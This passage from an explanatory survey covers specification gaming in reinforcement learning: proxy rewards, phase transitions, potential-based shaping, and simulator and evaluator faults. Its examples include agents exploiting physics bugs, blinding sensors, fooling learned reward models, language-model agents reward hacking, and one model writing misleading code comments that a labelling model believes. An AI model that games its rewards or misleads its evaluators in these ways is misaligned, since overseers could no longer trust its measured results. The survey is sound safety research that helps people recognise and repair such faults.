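| Traffic | Used speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitored speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gave health costs too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignored political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
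| Riverraid | Gave smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Used medical risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

One of the sudden changes happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commuting time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

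Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions. These transitions matter for safety because someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen little warning. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped much either, because it was strongly positive in most of the tests, even where optimising the proxy did harm.

Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a lower true reward in the larger networks, compared with three of the four ontological errors, but nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds of error. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward under the misweighted proxy, but longer training eventually did.

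The results also depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost to a low-income patient. A doctor might well have chosen medical risk as the true reward and judged the larger networks better.

More recent work has tested language models, which have already learned a great deal before they start a task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave models the grid and the available actions, but not the objective. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looped between two cells, stepping on and off the same arrow, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

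Çağatan and Zhao describe the loop as reward hacking, but it looks more like a repeated mistake, because it earned much less visible reward than racing as intended. Laps and loops both earn half a point per step, so either could earn at most about 25 points in a 50-step episode. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which raced as intended, averaged 24.07 points, while GPT-5-mini, which looped, averaged 9.43.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve performance on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted, and sometimes made it worse. This happened at every size, although the budget limited some runs of the largest model. Encouraging the models to explore and giving them more precise feedback on individual actions did not solve the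 problem.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let them quickly find something that earned reward and settle on it before trying the safer alternatives. In the 2022 results, greater capability led agents to discover more harmful strategies, but a learner can also get stuck on a faulty reward because it stops searching too soon.

### Progress rewards that cancel

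The bonus in the corridor is a shaping reward, and the dangers of such rewards were known long before CoastRunners. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent rode in circles. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on reward shaping, quotes their explanation that they had not punished it for riding away from the goal.

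Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. States nearer the goal would usually get higher numbers. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

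where γ is the discount factor. The extra reward is for a change in potential, so a learner that gains by moving forward has to give the gain back when it retreats. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the learner for being in a good state and keeps paying for as long as it stays there.

Suppose first that there is no discounting, so γ = 1. A learner that goes from state A to B to C and back to A receives

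[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. This holds for a loop of any length, so a learner cannot gain by going in circles.

With discounting, later rewards count for less, and the γ in the formula compensates for this. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials still cancel, which leaves γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(start) remains. This term is the same for every behaviour from a given starting state, so the shaping cannot change which behaviour is best.

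In the corridor, the designer can repair the bonus by setting Φ = 1 in cell 3 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the robot now gains 1 point on entering cell 3 and loses 1 on leaving. Direct delivery scores 10 + 1 − 1 = 10, and the long shuttle scores 10 + 19 − 19 = 10. With γ = 0.9, each entry earns 0.9, and the loss of 1 comes a step later, when it also counts for 0.9, so the two cancel exactly. Direct delivery is again worth 7.29, while the shuttle is worth about 0.16 because it delivers much later.

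This potential is safe but guides the robot poorly, since it penalises the robot for moving on from cell 3. A better one would rise with each cell up to cell 4, so that every step towards the goal except the last earned a reward. The last step would be penalised, but by the same amount for every delivery.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added state-to-state reward is always safe. The guarantee is only that the best behaviour under the original reward remains the best under the shaped one. If that behaviour is an exploit, shaping will preserve it, even if it depends on a physics bug or a broken sensor.

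This limits how far the theorem applies to the boat race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure in CoastRunners to a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and Leike and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their grid. But OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, so there was no separate reward for winning that better shaping could have preserved. In the grid, the intended behaviour is a loop, so a potential based on the boat's position would give no net reward for a completed lap. The designer would still need an underlying reward that adds reward for clockwise movement and subtracts it for anticlockwise movement.

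The designer also has to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise, if the corridor robot is in cell 3 when time runs out, it keeps a point that it should have had to give back. The theorem concerns which behaviour is best and doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates of future reward and on the size of the other rewards. They found that adding a constant to the potential could make the shaping more effective without changing the preferences it expresses.

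### Rewarding outcomes and checking the rule

Shaping is safest when the designer has already defined what counts as success. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, summarise standard textbook advice to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. A car's reward might therefore depend on reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and saving fuel, but not on staying near the centre of the lane.

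Knox and colleagues found that researchers often ignored this advice. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and judged that at least 13 rewarded particular ways of driving. One penalised lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, and none of the eight separated its shaping rewards from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

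"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function, some of them before any training. One is to choose two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way and see whether the reward function ranks them that way too. The paper compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which this comparison could be calculated, seven scored the crash higher.

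Another check asks how much risk a reward function would accept. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose parking earns 0, a successful trip earns 100 and a crash earns −900. Then p = 0.9, so the function favours driving even if nearly one trip in ten ends in a crash. A penalty of 900 may look severe until the designer does this calculation.

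By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine published reward functions for driving would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Real-world standards apply to all of the functions except one, which was for a racing video game.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty for crashing can teach a beginner never to move, but they think the designer should deal with this during training. The learner could start with a reasonably good driving policy, or the penalty could start small and rise to its proper value as the driving improves. The final reward should still reflect how bad a crash is.

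They also suggest checking a suspected loophole by changing a recorded episode as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the total reward before and after. In the corridor with the repeatable bonus, removing the shuttling lowers the total from 29 to 11, which makes the loophole obvious. This check works only after someone has noticed the behaviour, whereas comparing parking with crashing can expose a fault that no learner has yet exploited.

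OpenAI's suggestions after the boat race relied less on writing a better rule. An agent could imitate human players, who would nearly all try to finish the course. People could occasionally judge its performance, and even a little feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could learn from many racing games that finishing is usually the point. OpenAI warned that this last approach could fail if a new game differed from the old ones in an important way.

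Many designers watch what the agent does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This trial and error probably catches the most obvious loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular ones in the driving papers. But it can also fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so that the fault returns when either changes. Knox and colleagues accept using observed behaviour to tune a separate shaping reward, or to correct how the true reward measures outcomes, but not to adjust the true reward just because an agent is learning badly.

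## Faults in the environment or simulator

An environment fault lets a learner do something the designer meant to be impossible, even though the rule rewards a sensible outcome and the evaluator correctly records what happened. For example, a simulated creature that scores well for swimming fast may really have swum that fast in the simulated water, although a creature with the same body could not do so in real water.

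Four kinds of mistake cause these faults. A simulator can make numerical errors when it calculates motion, game code can contain a bug, a designer can forget to enforce a limit, and a learned world model can predict events that would never happen in the environment it imitates.

The corridor task shows why a learner would use such a mistake even when the reward is sound. Suppose the robot, which earns 10 for taking its parcel from cell 1 to cell 5, has a third action, shaking the parcel. This should only use up a step. But in cell 2, shaking makes the parcel overlap the side wall, and the collision code separates the parcel from the wall by throwing the robot and its parcel into cell 5.

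The robot can now move to cell 2, shake the parcel and deliver it on the second step. With a discount of 0.9 per step, this route is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 at the start, against 7.29 for walking to cell 5. The exploit is also easier to find, because a robot that picks among the three actions at random has a 1 in 9 chance of choosing the right two in a row, but only a 1 in 81 chance of walking straight to cell 5.

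Potential-based shaping would leave the gap of 1.71 unchanged. In a real corridor, a robot that had learned this trick would stop in cell 2 and shake its parcel until time ran out.

### Numerical errors

Simulators calculate motion in short time steps. The simplest method, Euler integration, treats velocity and force as constant during each step. It moves a body part by its current velocity times the step length, then updates the velocity using the current force. This works well for slow, smooth motion. But a part that swings back and forth should start slowing down or turning before the step is over. Euler integration misses this, so the part overshoots and ends up with slightly too much energy.

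If a part oscillates on a spring at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds, the error multiplies the part's energy by 1 + h²ω² at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow movement with ω = 1 gains about 1 percent more energy per second. A fast twitch with ω = 30, or about five cycles per second, gains 9 percent per step, which compounds to about a 5,500-fold increase after one second.

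Karl Sims ran into this problem when evolving swimmers. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used Euler integration, and some creatures exploited it by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Water resistance would have absorbed some of the extra energy, so the spring example shows only why fast twitching worked better than slow paddling. The simulator Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

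A bug in the collision code gave Sims's jumping creatures free energy. When a creature brought the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a reel of outtakes showing creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

In a later project, the creatures' own bodies determined how large the simulator's errors were. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cubes, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle. They usually scored a robot by how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cubes, which it assumed were more stable. Lehman and colleagues describe the exploit that followed:

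1. The creatures evolved to have only a few cubes, so the simulator used a long time step.
2. During that step, the lowest cubes sank into the ground before the simulator could detect a collision.
3. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cubes upwards.
4. The push added energy that the muscles had not supplied, and the creature vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

A cube moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds, or 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the corrective force is proportional to the depth, as with a spring, the energy it supplies grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can give the creature 100 times as much free energy.

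The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Banning vibration altogether would also have ruled out the Jitter, a gait in the published results that moves a robot forward by bouncing its back section up and down, apparently with energy from the simulated muscle.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes failed because of overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the memory a program has set aside for it. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the maximum returns it to 0. In 1997, Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick stop that put little stress on the aircraft, the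 cable and the pilot.

Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator. Some evolved programs created a force so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress, so a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft got a perfect score.

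Lehman and colleagues group this case with simulator bugs, but it borders on an evaluator fault. If the zero had also determined how the aircraft moved, the aircraft shouldn't have slowed down. The error may therefore have affected the stress calculation more than the motion, in which case the fault was in the measurement.

Feldt (1998) reports testing 80 evolved programs for this braking system on 10,000 cases each. Even that many tests can miss a simulator bug if they all run in the same simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the overflow gave Feldt the idea of using evolution to find software bugs, and this work helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

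### Bugs in game code

A game can calculate every number correctly and still do something its programmers never intended. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm on eight Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, had each copy play one game, and combined the changes in the 50 best copies to make the next network.

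In one of three training runs on Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, the agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The platforms blinked and the agent gained points until time ran out, finishing with nearly a million. The previous best score was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

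Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the second level failed to start. The game's original developers had worked on a different version and did not know about the bug. The classification of this case is disputed, but the obvious repair is to the code that should have started that level.

The exploit was unreliable. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Its average score was 263,242, roughly what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce. A researcher who saw only the average would not know that the agent usually did badly.

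In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train robots that evolve while the game is running, and they can put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, using a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from a hockey game in which a program that was about to lose used a bug to make an opposing player disappear and forced a draw.

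### Missing constraints

Sometimes the code works as written, but the designer has left something out. In one entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a simulated robot arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table, but it moved the table instead. Nothing in the entry suggests that the physics was wrong, and the designer could have prevented the behavior by fixing the table in place.

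Another entry describes an artificial life simulation in which creatures needed energy to survive but used none to give birth. One species evolved to stay in one place, mate and eat its young, so each birth in effect created food from nothing. Deducting each newborn's energy from its parents would probably have ended this behavior, because eating the young could then at best have returned the energy the parents had lost.

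A missing constraint can be hard to distinguish from a reward fault, as with the StarCraft agents that ran outside their area of control. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that designed a lens system twice as good as designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The designer could have either set a maximum thickness or lowered the score for thicker lenses.

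It helps to ask whether the designer would ever have accepted the behaviour in exchange for a better result. If no improvement in the image could justify a 20-metre lens, the designer meant to exclude such lenses, and the environment is missing a constraint. If thickness is only a drawback to weigh against image quality, the reward is missing a penalty for it. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions, which fits the second reading.

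### Errors in learned world models

A learned world model can replace several parts of a task at once. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that such a model starts from an initial state and predicts the observations, rewards and end of the episode that follow. The type of fault therefore depends on which prediction is wrong. Predicting the wrong reward is an evaluator fault, ending the episode at the wrong time is a termination rule fault, and being wrong about what happens next in the world is an environment fault.

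In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent earns 1 point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. From 10,000 recorded episodes of random play, one network learned to compress each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a small controller that played against these predictions instead of the real game.

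In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters in its predicted world from shooting at all in some episodes. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Survival was the right goal, and the agent achieved it in the predicted world, but these tricks don't work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the model was so easy to exploit. The model had learned from a limited set of episodes, and a controller that searches for high scores can find situations unlike any in those episodes, where the model's predictions are poor. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. Planners that use a learned model to compare possible actions have similar problems. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a report that such planners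 tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the environment the model represents worst.

Ha and Schmidhuber tried to fix the problem by making the predictions more random. They controlled the randomness with a setting called temperature, trained a controller at each of five temperatures, and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
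|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with the best scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that acted at random, which survived for 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shot fireballs, whatever the controller did, so it needed no trick to survive. Raising the temperature added noise, which brought back the fireballs and made the model harder to exploit.

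But too much noise makes the task too hard to learn. Scores in the model fell with every increase in temperature, while scores in the real game rose and then fell, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to use the real game to find that 1.15 worked best. Even at that temperature, results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 steps.

This kind of fault is likely to matter more as learned models replace hand-written simulators, a trend that Dharna and colleagues describe. *DreamTest* tests trained agents with a world model that predicts whether an agent would fail from a given starting configuration. A search can then look for failures without running every episode in the real environment. The search could have the same weakness as the Doom controller, since it may settle on configurations where the model's prediction is wrong. A tester would therefore want to use the real environment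 to confirm any failures the search finds.

### Bugs and legitimate surprises

A solution that researchers thought impossible is not always evidence of a fault in the simulator. They may have meant to rule it out, or they may only have assumed that it couldn't happen. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that searched for fast ways for a six-legged robot to walk, with each foot touching the ground for a different share of the time. The researchers assumed that no robot could walk with all six feet off the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a legitimate surprise, because the researchers had not tried to forbid it.

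A case involving a robot arm with a disabled gripper is harder to classify. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find ways for the arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open, and the fingers then held the box firmly.

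The robot arm case described by Lehman and colleagues is an environment fault, specifically a missing constraint. The researchers tried to prevent grasping by disabling the gripper's own movement, but they did not lock its fingers against an outside force, and the arm got round the restriction. Nothing in the account suggests that the physics was wrong, and a real gripper might also open if something hit it hard enough. If the researchers had only wanted to know how many positions a damaged arm could reach, the same behaviour would have been a success.

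Another arm, OSCAR-6, was supposed to reach a target in midair. Evolution took five times as long as it had before, and the researchers discovered that a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm had learned to turn its elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. The bug made the task harder, and the arm's solution was legitimate because no one had meant to stop it from turning.

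Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent has exploited a fault or an intended feature. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent found a way to make a key reappear. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes this to a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer, but notes that the game's makers may have intended it.

### Repairs and their limits

The most direct repair is to patch the bug, but a patch fixes only what someone has noticed. After physicists patched their model of carbon atoms, it produced a second impossible result. More general repairs are meant to block whole classes of exploits.

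Shorter time steps and better integration methods both reduce numerical errors, though neither would have fixed the bug in Q\*bert. In the spring example, cutting the step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds reduces the growth in the fast twitch's energy from about 5,500-fold per second to about 2.5-fold, but requires ten times as many steps. A better integration method can reduce the error more with less computation. If the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the spring's energy no longer grows without limit, provided that hω is less than 2.

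Energy checks can catch errors that the designer has not identified. The simulator adds up the work done by a creature's muscles and by outside forces, then rejects any episode in which the creature gained more energy than this total. Such a check should catch the twitching swimmers, the clapping jumpers and the robots that sank into the floor. But it must tolerate small rounding errors, and a learner may find an exploit that stays within that tolerance. The check also has no obvious use in a game where characters appear from nowhere by design.

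Designers can also vary the simulator's parameters, such as friction, mass and the length of the time step, so that an exploit that depends on exact values stops working reliably. Suppose the collision bug in the corridor is present in only a fraction q of episodes. A robot with a memory can shake the parcel once in cell 2 and walk on if nothing happens. From cell 2, that plan is worth 10q + 7.29(1 − q), while walking on immediately is worth 8.1. Shaking first is better if q is above about 0.30, so the bug can be absent from more than two-thirds of episodes and still affect what the robot learns.

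Even so, the variation makes the exploit much less harmful. In a real corridor, a robot trained this way would waste one step and then deliver the parcel, which is worth about 6.56, instead of shaking it until time ran out. Variation does not help, however, when a bug is present at every setting.

Physical experiments can need the same treatment. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. Testing each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have favoured circuits that worked more widely.

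A designer can also replay the behaviour in a second simulator, preferably one with a different physics engine. An exploit that depends on one engine's collision code will probably fail in the other. The Doom controllers with the best scores in the model relied on exploits that failed in the real game, which revealed them in the same way.

Legitimate behaviour can also fail this test. In the Atari experiments by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the best Breakout agent made a hole in one side of the brick wall and shot the ball through it, which is a good strategy. From some starting conditions, the same network quickly lost with only a few points. A behaviour that fails in a second simulator may therefore be fragile without being an exploit. An exploit can also pass the test if both simulators lack the same constraint. If neither designer has fixed the table in place, an arm that moves the table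 in one simulator will probably move it in the other.

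## Faults in the evaluator or sensor

In an evaluator fault, the learner gets credit for something that did not happen. The boat in CoastRunners did hit its targets, and Sims's twitching creatures did move fast through the simulated water, so neither is an evaluator fault.

Let τ be everything that happened in an episode, R(τ) the total that the specified reward gives for those events, and M(τ) the total that the learner receives. The evaluator is at fault when R(τ) and M(τ) differ. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly distinguishes between an inner reward and an observed one.

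Some differences are harmless. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, count a learned reward as perfectly aligned with the true one if the two differ only in scale and by a constant. When all episodes are equally long, such a difference does not change which behaviour is best. Small errors also do limited harm. Suppose M and R never differ by more than ε. If a is the behaviour with the highest measured reward and b is the one with the highest specified reward, then

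R(a) ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ R(b) − 2ε,

so a learner that maximises the measured reward loses at most 2ε. Everitt and colleagues mention a limit of this kind as a natural assumption but point out that all their examples violate it.

Measurement has two stages, and either can fail. Some input reaches the evaluator, such as a camera image or a file of results, and the evaluator turns it into a number. If I(τ) is the input and E is the scoring procedure, then M(τ) = E(I(τ)). This gives three forms of evaluator fault:

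- In a scoring error, the input is accurate but E gives it the wrong number.
- With a misleading input, the learner behaves in a way that makes I(τ) look like the record of a better episode.
- With an altered evaluator, the learner changes E itself or the files that E relies on, which is one kind of reward tampering.

### A shaded sensor in the corridor

In the corridor task, the robot earns 10 for taking its parcel from cell 1 to cell 5. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the direct route is worth 7.29. Suppose the sensor in cell 5 is a light detector that registers a delivery when the parcel's shadow falls on it, and the lamp hangs near cell 2. If the robot spends a step there holding the parcel in front of the lamp, the shadow covers the detector at the far end of the corridor.

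The robot moves to cell 2, shades the sensor and collects 10 on its second step, which ends the episode. The measured return is 10 × 0.9 = 9.0. The true return is 0, because the parcel never got past cell 2.

The collision bug in the same corridor threw the robot and its parcel from cell 2 to cell 5 and produced the same score.

| Behaviour | Measured return | Return under the specified reward | Where the parcel ends up |
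|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to cell 5 | 7.29 | 7.29 | Cell 5 |
| Using the collision bug | 9.0 | 9.0 | Cell 5 |
| Shading the sensor | 9.0 | 0 | Cell 2 |

The designer could not distinguish the two exploits from the scores, or even from a full log of when each reward arrived, and would have to locate the parcel without relying on the sensor. The difference matters for the repair because fixing the collision code would not stop the robot from casting a shadow, and a better sensor would still detect that the thrown parcel had arrived.

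The scores match only because the false delivery also ends the episode. If the episode continued until the parcel actually arrived, and the sensor triggered a reward of 10 on every step in shadow, the robot could collect that reward on each step from the second to the fortieth. The discounted total would be about 88.5, which a designer would probably notice.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a real case much like this one. An agent was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. It found that pressing an object against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after contact ended. The researchers attributed the behavior to a bug in the environment, but the sensor was what failed, so the case fits better in this section.

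### Evaluators that err by themselves

Some scoring errors cause bad behaviour without the learner having to find a loophole. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a case in which a bug in revised code flipped the sign of a text generator's reward, so that M was −R. Training pushed the model towards negative sentiment, and it produced obscene text. The bug also reversed a penalty term in the objective, and the text stayed fluent.

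More often, an evaluator is right about most behaviour and wrong about some behaviour that training makes common. The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues show this clearly. They trained agents on nine games without access to the score. An annotator watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model then learned to assign a reward to each moment of play so that its totals predicted the annotator's choices:

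P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted total rewards of the two clips. If the totals differ by 1, the model predicts that the annotator will choose the higher one about 73 percent of the time.

In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that made its choices based on the game's score. This makes the case unusually easy to classify, because the specified reward is known exactly and anyone can compare it with the measured one.

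Normally the researchers kept collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model as the agent improved. To test the finished models, they froze the one from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the actual score collapsed.

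*Specification Gaming Examples* describes errors that agents found in the reward model in three games. In Hero, the model rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave a reward too early, for a movement that looked as if it would end with the agent grabbing a key. In Private Eye, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't.

A likely explanation is that the earlier agents usually hit what they aimed at, so the reward model could predict the annotator's choices well without learning to distinguish a hit from a near miss. Near misses may even earn the new agent more reward than hits, since it can shoot at a surviving spider again.

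Other learned evaluators have failed in similar ways. In one spreadsheet entry, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a classifier trained on images of the finished task. The robot moved its arm in a way unlike any failure in the classifier's training data. The classifier assigned success a probability of 1.0, although the robot had not solved the task.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case from Rainbow Teaming, a project that searched automatically for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search saved the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of these prompts were so strange that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the collection of saved prompts filled up with attacks that didn't work.

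### Inputs that the learner shapes

A sound scoring procedure can also fail because of the information it receives. This happened with the simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object. Dharna and colleagues explain that a person compared pairs of short video clips of the hand, all showing the scene from a single angle.

In a flat image with few depth cues, a hand in front of an object can look the same whether it is touching the object or hovering well short of it. A real grasp τ₁ and a fake one τ₂ then produce the same input, I(τ₁) = I(τ₂), so any evaluator E, however careful, has to give them the same score.

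A learner can exploit a sensor's blind spot without interfering with the sensor. The owner of a Roomba robot vacuum connected it to a neural network, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back.

In one of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them and earns reward for each plant that appears to be watered. At each step, every plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out. One cell contains a bucket that covers the agent's head when it steps there, making every plant appear watered. The agent can stay there and collect the maximum reward for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps. If all the plants were wet at the start and the agent went straight to the bucket, only about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰)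 would still be wet after 100 steps.

As with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, the type of fault depends on whether the rule was about plants being watered or only appearing watered. Here a hidden performance measure counts the plants that are actually watered, so the designers' intent is clear, and the case fits best as an evaluator fault.

Leike and colleagues also ask how the agent could be expected to know that the bucket is a cheat. Its observations and reward would be the same if stepping into that cell had turned on a sprinkler, which would be an excellent solution.

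#### The Oracle in NetHack

In the Oracle task, an agent playing NetHack earns a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to choose between pairs of game messages. They trained a reward model on those choices and added the reward model's output to the task's reward. The resulting agent succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. Dharna and colleagues, citing a 2024 version of the work, give the success rate as 40 percent.

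According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent stayed on the first level instead of travelling to the Oracle. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. This made the character hallucinate, and in NetHack a hallucinating character sees every monster change into a random other one at each step. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the task's reward function, which relied on the displayed appearance, recorded a success.

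The agent only has to wait for this to work. If a monster takes one of 400 appearances at random on each step, an agent that stays beside it for 400 steps has a 1 − (399/400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent chance of seeing the Oracle at least once.

The faulty evaluator here was the task's own success check, not the reward model trained on the language model's preferences. But that reward model probably helped the agent find the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on it alone killed more monsters and survived longer, which would give an agent more time to reach rare parts of the game. They call this kind of failure "misalignment by composition", in which adding a sensible reward to the task's reward produces an agent that fails at the task.

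#### Phantom items in Minecraft

OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse. They first trained it to imitate human players from online videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining useful items. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory without the player making it or spending any materials.

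The agent learned to do this and received the reward for crafting. The reward function was reading the wrong record. The game still kept track of what the agent had really made, since it recorded no crafting event and players cannot use a phantom item. The glitch is a bug in the game, so this could arguably be called an environment fault instead.

The exploit was also a poor way to earn reward. A phantom crafting table can't be used to make a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never reached the more valuable items that depend on one. An agent that started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not get stuck on the exploit. The researchers attributed this to the model having learned the basic steps of gathering and crafting more firmly. An evaluator fault can therefore hold a learner back even when the intended behaviour would earn a higher measured reward, if the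 learner finds the exploit first.

#### Misleading comments

Misleading text can cause a language model to misjudge another program's work. ACES uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires, in order to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments describing its code as requiring advanced skills. Dharna and colleagues report that the labelling model repeated these descriptions even when the code was trivial, so most of the archive filled up and looked diverse.

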